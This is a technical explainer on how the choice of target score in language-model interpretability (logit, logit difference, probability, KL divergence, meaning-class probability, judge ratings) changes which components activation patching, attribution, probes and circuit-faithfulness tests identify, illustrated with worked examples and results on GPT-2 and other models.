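# How token-exact and paraphrase-invariant objectives change what interpretability methods find

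## What does an interpretability method explain, and when do two outputs count as the same?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For language models, the networks behind chatbots, it mostly involves finding which internal components or input words bring about a given piece of text. In many methods, a researcher changes something and measures the effect on the output. To do this, the researcher first has to reduce the output to a single number, the target score. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey the causal methods and express the effect of any component as the difference in some output metric *m* before and after an intervention on that component. The formula works for any *m*, so the researcher has to choose one.

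The choice matters because a model can say the same thing in many ways. If someone asks whether Chicago is in Canada, the model could deny it by answering "No", "False" or "That isn't right". Suppose that switching off one component changes the model's answer from "No" to "False". The component looks important if the target score is the probability of the word "No", but unimportant if the score is the probability that the model denies the claim. Both results are correct, because the component affects how the model words its denial but not whether it denies the claim.

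The probability of "No" is a token-exact score, which changes when the model rewords its output without changing the meaning. The probability of a denial is a meaning-level, or paraphrase-invariant, score, which stays the same when only the wording changes.

### From tokens to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the usual design, processes them. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them, so each position in the text carries a running total (the "residual stream"). Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention heads move information between positions. Each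 head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention can carry information about the tower to the word "in". The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. The numbers that these parts compute are the model's activations.

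After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The next token depends on the logits at the last position of the text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that only this position has access to the entire input, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A twenty-token response takes twenty rounds, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the twenty tokens picked.

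The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so every token competes with every other, including its synonyms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem "surface form competition". For example, "computer" and "PC" can take probability from each other even though they stand for the same concept. Another problem is that the first token of a response may not settle what the response means, since "That isn't right" and "That is right" begin with the same word.

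### Where the score enters each method

Researchers use activation patching to find which internal components affect a model's output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the answer is "Paris", and the researcher stores the model's activations. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the answer is "Rome". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component, such as a single attention head, with its stored value from the clean run. If the score for the target answer moves back towards its clean value, that component carries information relevant to the difference between the prompts. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest. If the score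 is the probability of "Paris", a patch that led the model to write "the capital of France" would get no credit for that answer.

An activation patching result always depends on the pair of prompts as well as the score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that store the language of the prompt.

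Researchers often assemble the components they find into a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. They test it by disabling everything else and checking how much of the target score remains. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define this faithfulness as

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

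where m(M) is the average score of the full model, m(C) the average score with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) the average score with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's score. Their test was verb agreement: after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and *m* was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. In the model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. That is a strong result about "are" against "is". It leaves open what happens to "were" or "have", which do not enter the score on that example.

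Papers also define faithfulness differently. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the gap between the clean and the corrupted score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness as the KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) from the full model's predictions to the circuit's at the last position, so a lower number is better. A claim that a circuit is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it names the score.

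Input attribution instead gives credit to the words of the input. A researcher can delete a word and record how much the target score drops, or use the model's gradients to compute how sensitive the score is to each word. Ferrando and colleagues note that the target is usually the logit or probability of one predicted token, and warn that competition between equivalent tokens can distort the result, because both grammatical fit and meaning affect that number. For generated text, the result also depends on which tokens are eligible for credit. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token is eligible, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which the model wrote itself, but if only the prompt is eligible, the credit concentrates on "black".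 A researcher can also make the whole French sentence the target. Nguyen advises researchers to state the score, the output it belongs to, the eligible words, the generation process and whatever stays fixed.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's activations. The training label can take the place of an output score. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple statements labeled true or false, so the model did not have to give a verdict in words. A probe that only tracked likely text would do badly on statements of the form "The city of Paris is not in France", for which truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text correlated at −0.63. Labels can also come from the model's own answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) groups sampled answers that mean the same thing, then uses a label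 that measures how far the answers disagree in meaning. Ferrando and colleagues repeat the standard caution that an accurate probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not that the model uses that property.

### From a single token to a judge's rating

Target scores range roughly from the logit of a single token, which depends most on wording, to a judge's rating, which depends least. The logit difference subtracts the logit of a rival token, for instance "No" minus "Yes". The probability of a token takes all the competing logits into account. KL divergence compares the entire distribution over next tokens with the original one. It favours no answer, but it counts any shift between words as a change. Sequence log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of every token in a fixed response, so it can cover all of "That isn't right", but only in that wording. The probability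 of a meaning class adds up the probabilities of all responses that say the same thing. Finally, a judge, either a person or another language model, rates whether a response has a stated property, such as denying the claim.

Suppose a model has three possible one-word answers: "No" with probability 0.5, "False" with 0.3 and "Yes" with 0.2. Patch A moves 0.3 of probability from "No" to "False", and patch B moves the same amount from "No" to "Yes". Each patch leaves the logit of the remaining answer unchanged.

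| Target score | Before | After patch A | After patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "No", relative to its start | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Logit difference, "No" minus "Yes" | 0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Probability of "No" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Log-likelihood of the response "No" | −0.69 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Probability of the class "denial" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
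| Share of answers a perfect judge rates as denials | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Three of the scores are identical for patch A, which changes a word, and patch B, which changes the model's verdict. KL divergence is nearly the same for both. The logit difference distinguishes them better, since patch B moves it twice as far, but it still shows a large effect for patch A, which leaves the chance of a denial unchanged.

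Heimersheim and Nanda sensibly advise computing several scores, and treat agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one alone. But their main candidates (logit difference, log-probability, probability, accuracy) all depend on particular answer tokens, such as "Mary" against "John", so they can all indicate a different answer when only the wording has changed.

How often this distinction matters depends on the task. A name like "Mary" has hardly any synonyms, so the distinction hardly matters when the answers are names. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the answer could be spelled several ways. Before training their probes, Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where the model stored its verdict, with log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) as the score. In the late activations that encoded the prediction, the top logits belonged to "true", "True" and "TRUE", but the score counted only "TRUE". This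 probably had little effect on the results, because the prompt contained solved examples in capitals, which push the model towards that spelling. A free conversation has no such examples to make one wording more likely.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that when a listed answer such as "whirlpool bath" competes with synonyms such as "bath" and "bathtub", the competition cannot change which listed answer is most probable as long as the total probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. This guarantee doesn't cover the size of a patching effect, which can shift well before the top answer changes.

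### When two outputs mean the same

A score based on meaning needs a rule for deciding when two outputs mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) propose that two responses mean the same if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" on its own is not a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence. In their illustration, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The model looks uncertain if each wording is counted separately, but the first two answers share a meaning, which has a total probability of 0.9.

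Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, also argue that equivalence should be judged relative to a question. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share their topic and most of their words, so a general measure of similarity tends to group them together, though they contradict each other. In linguistics, *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* reaches a related conclusion about human conversation, that which answers are equivalent depends on what the speakers already take for granted. If both speakers know that two expressions refer to the same individual, a statement using one can answer a question using the other.

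In practice, judges often apply looser standards than mutual entailment. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), human raters decide whether a second answer could replace the first without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. The test is directional, since a fuller answer may replace a sparse one but not the reverse. *SAGE-QA* (2026) has a language model grade sameness from 0 to 1, with 0.80 to 0.94 for answers that overlap substantially but contain a meaningful omission or addition. Someone still has to decide how to divide graded answers into classes, because A may be close to B, and B to C, while A and C differ more.

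A meaning class is best understood as a set of outputs that a researcher treats as equivalent for a particular purpose. "No", "False" and "That isn't right" belong together if the question is whether the model denies the claim. "I doubt it" belongs with them if the question is whether the model leans toward accepting or rejecting the claim, but not if the question is how confident the model is.

### Rewording the prompt and rewording the answer

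Inputs can be reworded as well as outputs, and the two are easy to confuse. Prompt rewording changes the words of the input but keeps the task, as when "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of". Answer rewording expresses the same output in other words, as when "Paris" becomes "the French capital". A method can be invariant to one and not the other. For example, a patching study might find the same attention heads for fifty phrasings of the Eiffel Tower prompt, using the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" as the score each time. The finding holds across prompt rewordings, but it doesn't show which heads produce the answer "the French capital". Another researcher might sample a hundred answers to one fixed prompt and have a judge group them by meaning. A score based on those groups ignores how the answers are worded, but the components it identifies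 may be specific to that prompt.

A truth probe uses a model's activations to classify a statement as true or false. The model gives no answer that could be reworded, but rewording the statement can affect the probe. For example, "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" mean the same thing. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". This suggests that a probe trained on one phrasing could mislabel true statements as false and false ones as true in the other. In the 70B model, the two directions coincided.

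How researchers read a model's answer can also affect how stable it looks when the prompt changes. On multiple-choice questions, they often take the option with the highest first-token probability as the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared these first-token answers with the ones that instruction-tuned models (those with extra training to follow instructions) wrote out. The first-token answers heavily misrepresented the written ones and were more sensitive to the prompt's format. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes. The two kinds of answer were about equally robust only when they matched, which was true of only one tested model, Mistral. Both studies measured behaviour, not internal components, but they suggest that some apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from scoring a single token.

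## Why can logit difference, probability and KL divergence disagree?

Logit difference, probability and KL divergence can all be computed from the same logits at a single position. If they give different answers about how much a component matters, the difference comes from their formulas, because the model did the same thing each time. The easiest way to compare the formulas is by their gradients. The gradient of a score shows how fast the score changes as the logit of each token in the vocabulary rises. A zero means that small changes to that token's logit have no effect on the score.

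The logit of token i is z(i), and its probability is p(i), which softmax computes by dividing exp z(i) by the sum of exp z(j) over all tokens j in the vocabulary. The target token is t, a rival token is r, and q(i) is the probability of token i in the clean run, before any intervention. C is a meaning class of single tokens, such as "No" and "False", and P(C) is their total probability. A bracket such as [i = t] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

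| Target score | Formula | Gradient: change per unit of z(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | z(t) | [i = t] |
| Logit difference | z(t) − z(r) | [i = t] − [i = r] |
| Log-probability | log p(t) | [i = t] − p(i) |
| Probability | p(t) | p(t) × ([i = t] − p(i)) |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ q(j) log(q(j)/p(j)) | p(i) − q(i) |
| Log-probability of a meaning class | log P(C) | [i in C] × p(i)/P(C) − p(i) |

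The logarithm of softmax is log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ exp z(j). The derivative of the first term with respect to z(i) is 1 for the target token and 0 for any other token. We subtract the derivative of log Σ exp z(j), which is exp z(i) / Σ exp z(j), or p(i). The gradient of the probability is the log-probability gradient multiplied by p(t), because a small change in p(t) equals p(t) times the change in its logarithm.

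Only the term −Σ q(j) log p(j) in the KL divergence depends on the current logits. It has the form of cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives its gradient as the current probability minus the target probability. The log probability of the meaning class, log P(C), is the log of the sum of exp z(j) over the class, minus the log of the same sum over the whole vocabulary. Its gradient is therefore the distribution restricted to the class and rescaled to add up to one, minus the full distribution.

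### Shifts that all logits share

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the model's probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Of the scores in the table, only the raw logit changes, and it changes by the full amount added.

Lerma and Lucas, who studied image classifiers, point out that two trained networks can behave identically around some input while the gradients of their logits differ greatly. A map of the important pixels could therefore look different for networks that do the same thing. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows how to produce such a case by adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit, which changes the logits' gradients arbitrarily but leaves the loss unchanged.

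This also happens by accident. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tested AttnLRP, an input attribution method whose credits add up to the number being explained. In GPT-2, the target's raw logit was around −100, an arbitrary offset. Explaining that logit gave negative total credit on 99.5% of examples and inverted the map of helpful and harmful words, and only 6% of the maps passed a faithfulness test. After the vocabulary's average logit was subtracted, 99% passed. A logit difference would also have removed the offset. Heimersheim and Nanda say that raw logits tend to work in practice, and that a common interpretability library centres them by default, which helps.

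### Answers that are nearly certain or nearly impossible

The gradient of a probability with respect to its own logit is p(t) × (1 − p(t)), which is largest when the probability is one half and close to zero at both extremes. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a component that adds 2 to a logit can therefore raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-probability has the gradient 1 − p(t), so it also flattens out when the probability is near one, but it stays sensitive when the probability is near zero.

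Probability can miss components that push an answer down because it cannot fall below zero, a floor that logit difference doesn't have. In a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small contains attention heads, called negative name movers, that push down the correct name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping a name, which reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03. No patch could then lower that average by more than 0.03, however strongly the head suppressed the answer, and one of the two known negative heads went undetected when they measured probability.

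*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Its method traces credit back from a target logit, and the paper reports that stopping at the logit, before softmax, makes the method miss suppressive mechanisms such as the negative name movers. Since Zhang and Nanda found both heads with logit difference, the limitation probably comes from how the method distributes credit rather than from logits in general. However, a single logit does not capture any suppression that helps the target only by lowering its rivals' logits.

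Probability and log-probability always rank the possible answers the same way, but they can rank the input words differently. Nguyen attributes this to the extra factor p(t), the probability of the target, in the gradient of the probability. This factor can change the ranking in Integrated Gradients, the method Nguyen used, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Because p(t) changes along the path, the two scores weight parts of the path differently. In a single gradient on a single prompt, p(t) is the same for every input word, so it can't change their ranking.

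### What KL divergence gains and loses

KL divergence doesn't need a target token. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that tests a model's connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. The paper recommends KL partly because it works for any next-token task without anyone choosing which answers to compare. It also found KL the simplest and most robust score to optimise, though KL did less well on one task.

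KL also increases when a circuit's output deviates from the full model's in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, on other scores, a circuit that leaves out negative heads can recover more than the full model's performance and so look better than it is. The KL divergence of such a circuit goes up because its output has moved away from the model's. But KL also goes up for changes unrelated to the task.

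In the clean run, p equals q, so KL is at its minimum of zero and its whole gradient is zero. Basic attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, instead of running the model again each time, so with KL it would give every connection a score of zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and use task-specific scores such as logit difference instead. Ordinary activation patching doesn't have this problem, because it measures the actual change in KL.

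When a disturbance to the clean run is small, KL is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the clean probabilities, so halving the disturbance cuts KL to about a quarter. Most connections in a model matter little, and their KL scores are so tiny that rounding errors can be larger than the scores themselves. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) removed connections from GPT-2 models one at a time and scored them at the software's default precision. In three settings, 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores were negative or more than 10% off. The errors barely changed the ranking of the connections in the setting with 19%, so they don't necessarily spoil a circuit. Computing KL directly from the logits avoided the errors altogether.

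KL can also be hard to interpret when the model is nearly certain of its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that the effects it measured with KL were unstable in a model whose answers had become almost deterministic after reinforcement learning, and suggested that some of the large values came from comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

### The case for logit difference

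When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most, mainly because it fits the way a transformer works. The logits are computed from the residual stream, which sums the components' outputs, so apart from a normalisation step just before the final matrix, the components' direct contributions to the logit difference add up. For example, if "John" is the repeated name, a component that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the "Mary" minus "John" logit difference, whatever the other components do.

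Logit difference can give components partial credit. Suppose that "Mary" starts 2.5 logits behind "John" and that four components each add 1 to the difference, so that "Mary" ends up 1.5 ahead. Logit difference gives each component the same credit. Accuracy gives them none, because restoring a single component leaves "John" in front and removing a single one leaves "Mary" in front. If these two names are the only options, restoring the first component raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.08 to 0.18, but restoring the third raises it from 0.38 to 0.62. Probability therefore gives identical components different credit depending on the order in which they are restored. Accuracy can also disagree with KL divergence because accuracy depends on a threshold. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer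 while a larger one elsewhere leaves it unchanged.

Logit difference also lets researchers choose which question to test. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model produce a name but not choose between Mary and John, so the subtraction removes its effect. Logit difference would therefore be the wrong score for someone who wants to know why the model produces a name at all.

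The logit difference also leaves out every token except the chosen pair. A patch could add 10 to the logit of "the", so that the model no longer produces either name, and the logit difference would stay the same. The logit difference can also rise when a patch only damages the model. The corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so pushing it towards a uniform guess raises the difference. If the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that makes the two names equally likely brings it to 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

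Zhang and Nanda divide the patching effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery. A small gap can make this ratio misleading. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that circuits can look highly unfaithful on examples where the full model's effect is small, and treats this as an artefact of the ratio, not a major defect in the circuit. Summing the effects over all examples before dividing reduces the problem.

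The logit difference is linear in the logits, but the logits are not linear in the activations of earlier layers, because a change there passes through further attention heads and MLPs. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that gradient estimates of patching effects were only weakly related to the actual effects (R² = 0.27).

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer scores taken after softmax, because these ignore shifts that apply equally to all logits, but they make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is nearly certain. Logit difference also ignores these shifts and avoids the vanishing gradients, so it is a good measure when the task is a choice between two tokens. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how models pick a letter in multiple-choice questions. It used logits to find components that demote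 particular letters, and probabilities to see how the letters ranked against the rest of the vocabulary and to compare models with different logit scales.

### A change of wording and a change of verdict

To see how the scores treat synonyms, suppose the next token after the question about Chicago can be "No", "False", "Yes" or something else ("Other"), with logits 2, 1, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 13.83. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The probability of a denial, "No" or "False", is 0.73.

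Suppose that ablating component A (switching it off) swaps the logits of "No" and "False", and ablating component B swaps those of "No" and "Yes". Without A, the model would usually output "False", which is still a denial, but without B it would usually output "Yes".

| Target score | Clean run | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "No" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability of "No" | −0.63 | −1.63 | −1.63 |
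| Probability of "No" | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from the clean run, in nats | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Logit difference, "No" minus "Yes" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability of a denial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

In each case, only two tokens change, and they exchange probabilities of 0.534 and 0.197. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so its natural logarithm is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.534 − 0.197 = 0.34 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A and B have exactly the same KL because "False" and "Yes" started with the same logit. With different starting logits, the KL values would differ, but only because of how likely the two words were, not what they mean. Probability and KL therefore do not distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning.

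As in the earlier example, logit difference gives A half as much credit as B. The result also depends on which denial the researcher picks. If the score is "False" minus "Yes", the clean value is 0 and rises to 1 without A, so A now appears to work against the denial.

Averaging the logits of the two denials before subtracting "Yes" would fix this example: the score is 0.5 in the clean run, 0.5 without A and −1 without B. Chen and colleagues take a similar approach to prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 is valid. An earlier study of this task had subtracted the total probability of the invalid endings from that of the valid ones. Chen and colleagues instead used the difference between the two groups' average logits, which suits a method that needs a linear target. But an average counts every token equally, while a group's total probability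 weights each token by how likely the model is to produce it. If a third denial had a logit of −5, lowering it to −11 would reduce the average by 2 but have practically no effect on the model's output.

In the clean run, raising the logit of "False" lowers the log-probability of "No" at a rate of 0.20, because probabilities must sum to one. It also raises the log-probability of a denial, which either word can express, at a rate of 0.07. A component that promotes "False" therefore gets negative credit under the token-exact score and positive credit under the paraphrase-invariant score.

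A gradient estimate can still be wrong with a meaning-level score. Ablating A lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and raises that of "False" by 1. The gradient of the log-probability of a denial is 0.20 with respect to the "No" logit and 0.07 with respect to the "False" logit, so attribution patching would predict a fall of about 0.12. The true change is zero, because the ablation swaps the two logits and leaves the total probability of a denial the same. The estimate fails because the gradient is accurate only for small changes in the logits, and ablating A causes large ones.

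Whether A should get credit depends on the behaviour under study. A meaning-level score gives it none, which suits a study of why the model denies the claim but not one of why it says "No" rather than "False". Some research is about word choice itself, such as work on politeness or on which language a model replies in. The log-probability of "No" is the log-probability of a denial (the verdict) plus the log-probability of "No" given a denial (the word choice). Ablating either A or B lowers this sum by exactly 1 nat. For A, the whole drop comes from word choice, whereas for B, 0.62 nats come from the verdict and 0.38 from word choice, because the remaining denials are split evenly between "No" and "False".

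## Do different token-level scores find different circuits?

The formulas show that two scores can rate the same component differently, but not how often this happens in a real model. In experiments so far, logit difference, probability and KL divergence usually identify the same strongest components. Their results differ more for weaker components and for those that make the answer less likely. The size of these differences depends heavily on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Most direct comparisons used GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, and nearly all used scores tied to particular tokens.

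### Attention heads in the indirect object task

Zhang and Nanda compared the three scores on GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task ("When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to"). An earlier study had mapped a circuit for this task, so they could check their results against it. In that circuit, duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also includes the two negative name movers.

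They used 500 prompts and corrupted the second "John" in two ways. Token replacement swaps it for "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Noise corruption adds large random numbers to the vector that represents the word. They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average.

| Class of head | In the known circuit | Replacement: probability | Replacement: logit difference | Replacement: KL | Noise: probability | Noise: logit difference | Noise: KL |
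|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With token replacement, all three scores picked out the same five helpful heads. They differed only on head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), the negative name mover that went undetected with probability because the right answer was already so unlikely. Its effect of −0.022 was fairly close to the −0.027 needed for a negative head to count, and a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations would have detected it.

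The differences between scores are also small compared with how much they all missed. The best combination found 8 of these 13 heads, and every combination missed at least two of the three name movers.

### How the corruption changes the comparison

The scores differed more under noise than under token replacement. Probability and KL no longer identified name mover 9.9 or S-inhibition head 8.10, while logit difference still did. Head 0.10 also appeared harmful under probability and KL, although it helps on clean prompts by signalling that a name is repeated. In total, logit difference and KL gave different results for four heads under noise and none under token replacement.

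Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement keeps this pattern but swaps the names, whereas noise splits the attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the logit difference back to 1.04 times its clean value after token replacement, but only to 0.49 times after noise. The scores may therefore disagree under noise partly because the model no longer works normally.

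The corruption also determines how far a probability can fall. Under noise, "Mary" kept an average probability of 0.13, which was high enough to detect both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones ("Alice and Bob … Carol"), the probability of "Mary" dropped to 0.0005. They could then no longer detect either head with probability, though they still could with logit difference.

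In another experiment, they left the second "John" alone and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". This changed which part of the circuit was visible. Under every score, the S-inhibition heads disappeared from the results and the name movers appeared instead. The choice of score still determined whether the negative heads were included. Logit difference found all three name movers and both negative heads. KL found the three name movers but neither negative head, so its success with negative heads in the main experiment doesn't generalise.

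### Weaker effects in other tasks

The scores differed more on a task where a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Zhang and Nanda patched each head at each position. With token replacement, they detected seven head-position pairs using logit difference, three using KL and two using probability. The two pairs found with probability were also in the other lists and usually had the largest effects. Logit difference may have found more pairs because it is more sensitive or because it produces more false positives, but this comparison can't show which.

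In the greater-than task, where the model completes the year in which a war ended, the probability score was the total probability of all valid endings. With token replacement, all three scores identified heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Logit difference and KL also identified head 6.9, which other methods had found too, so the probability score likely missed a real part of the circuit. Noise produced much messier results. Head 6.1 was harmful according to logit difference but helpful according to probability and KL.

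The detection rule may explain some of these gaps, because it compares each head's effect with the spread of effects under the same score. If a score gives a few heads very large effects, as probability can, the spread grows and moderately important heads fall below the threshold.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

The choice of score can also change where in the prompt a computation seems to take place. An influential earlier study proposed that models recall facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

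| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token seems over four times as important as the middle ones with probability and token replacement, but less important than them with logit difference and noise. In this experiment, the score matters somewhat more than the corruption. Switching from probability to logit difference divides the ratio of last-token to middle-token importance by 3.5 under token replacement and by 2.3 under noise. Switching from token replacement to noise divides it by 2.5 for probability and 1.6 for logit difference. The last token also seemed more important with probability in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

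A likely explanation is that probability exaggerates large effects when the right answer starts out very unlikely. On these prompts the average logit difference was 6.85 in the clean run, and so −6.85 after token replacement, because each prompt in a pair serves as the corrupted version of the other. If only two answers are possible, a patch that adds 2 to the corrupted run's logit difference raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.008, and a patch that adds 6 raises it from 0.001 to 0.30. The second effect is then three times as large as the first by logit difference, but about 44 times as large by probability.

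The type of corruption mattered more than the score in identifying which layers recall the fact. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but with token replacement the peak was hardly visible under either score.

Some scores exaggerate peaks even further. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J used a score that divided the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda found an extremely sharp peak when they used this score with token replacement. They traced the peak to the denominator, which was usually tiny and so magnified the differences between layers.

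### Multiple-choice answers in newer models

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared logits and probabilities in more recent models, including the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct. They applied the model's final matrix to the vector at each layer to see which answer letter that vector favoured. By both measures, layers 26 and 29 raised the chosen letter the most. Layer 31 looked important only by logits, because it raised the logits of all tokens and left the probabilities unchanged.

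In layer 29, the MLP raised the logits of all the answer letters, while the attention heads separated the chosen letter from the others. The MLP therefore scores high on a raw logit but near zero on the logit difference between two letters. Zhang and Nanda described a similar hypothetical case, in which a head raises the logits of all names.

The choice of score made less difference to which attention heads stood out. Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked heads once by the sum of their effects on the answer letters and once by the difference between those effects. The heads that promoted letters in general were mostly the same ones that favoured one letter over another. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect on any letter.

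Looking at the whole vocabulary also showed that when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not among the options, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. A logit difference between Q and Z would have missed this because it leaves out A, B, C and D.

### Rating a finished circuit

Researchers also use scores to rate a circuit after finding it. The team that mapped the indirect object circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept logit difference as the score and varied other details of the test. Some versions of the test gave results above 100% and others gave results below zero.

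One of these details is the order of averaging and dividing. The original team averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. On a few prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands. For example, if the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1 on the same prompts, the ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

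The figure also depended on the ablation method. The 87% came from replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over other prompts. Replacing it with the output from a single other prompt gave lower figures, and ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave higher ones.

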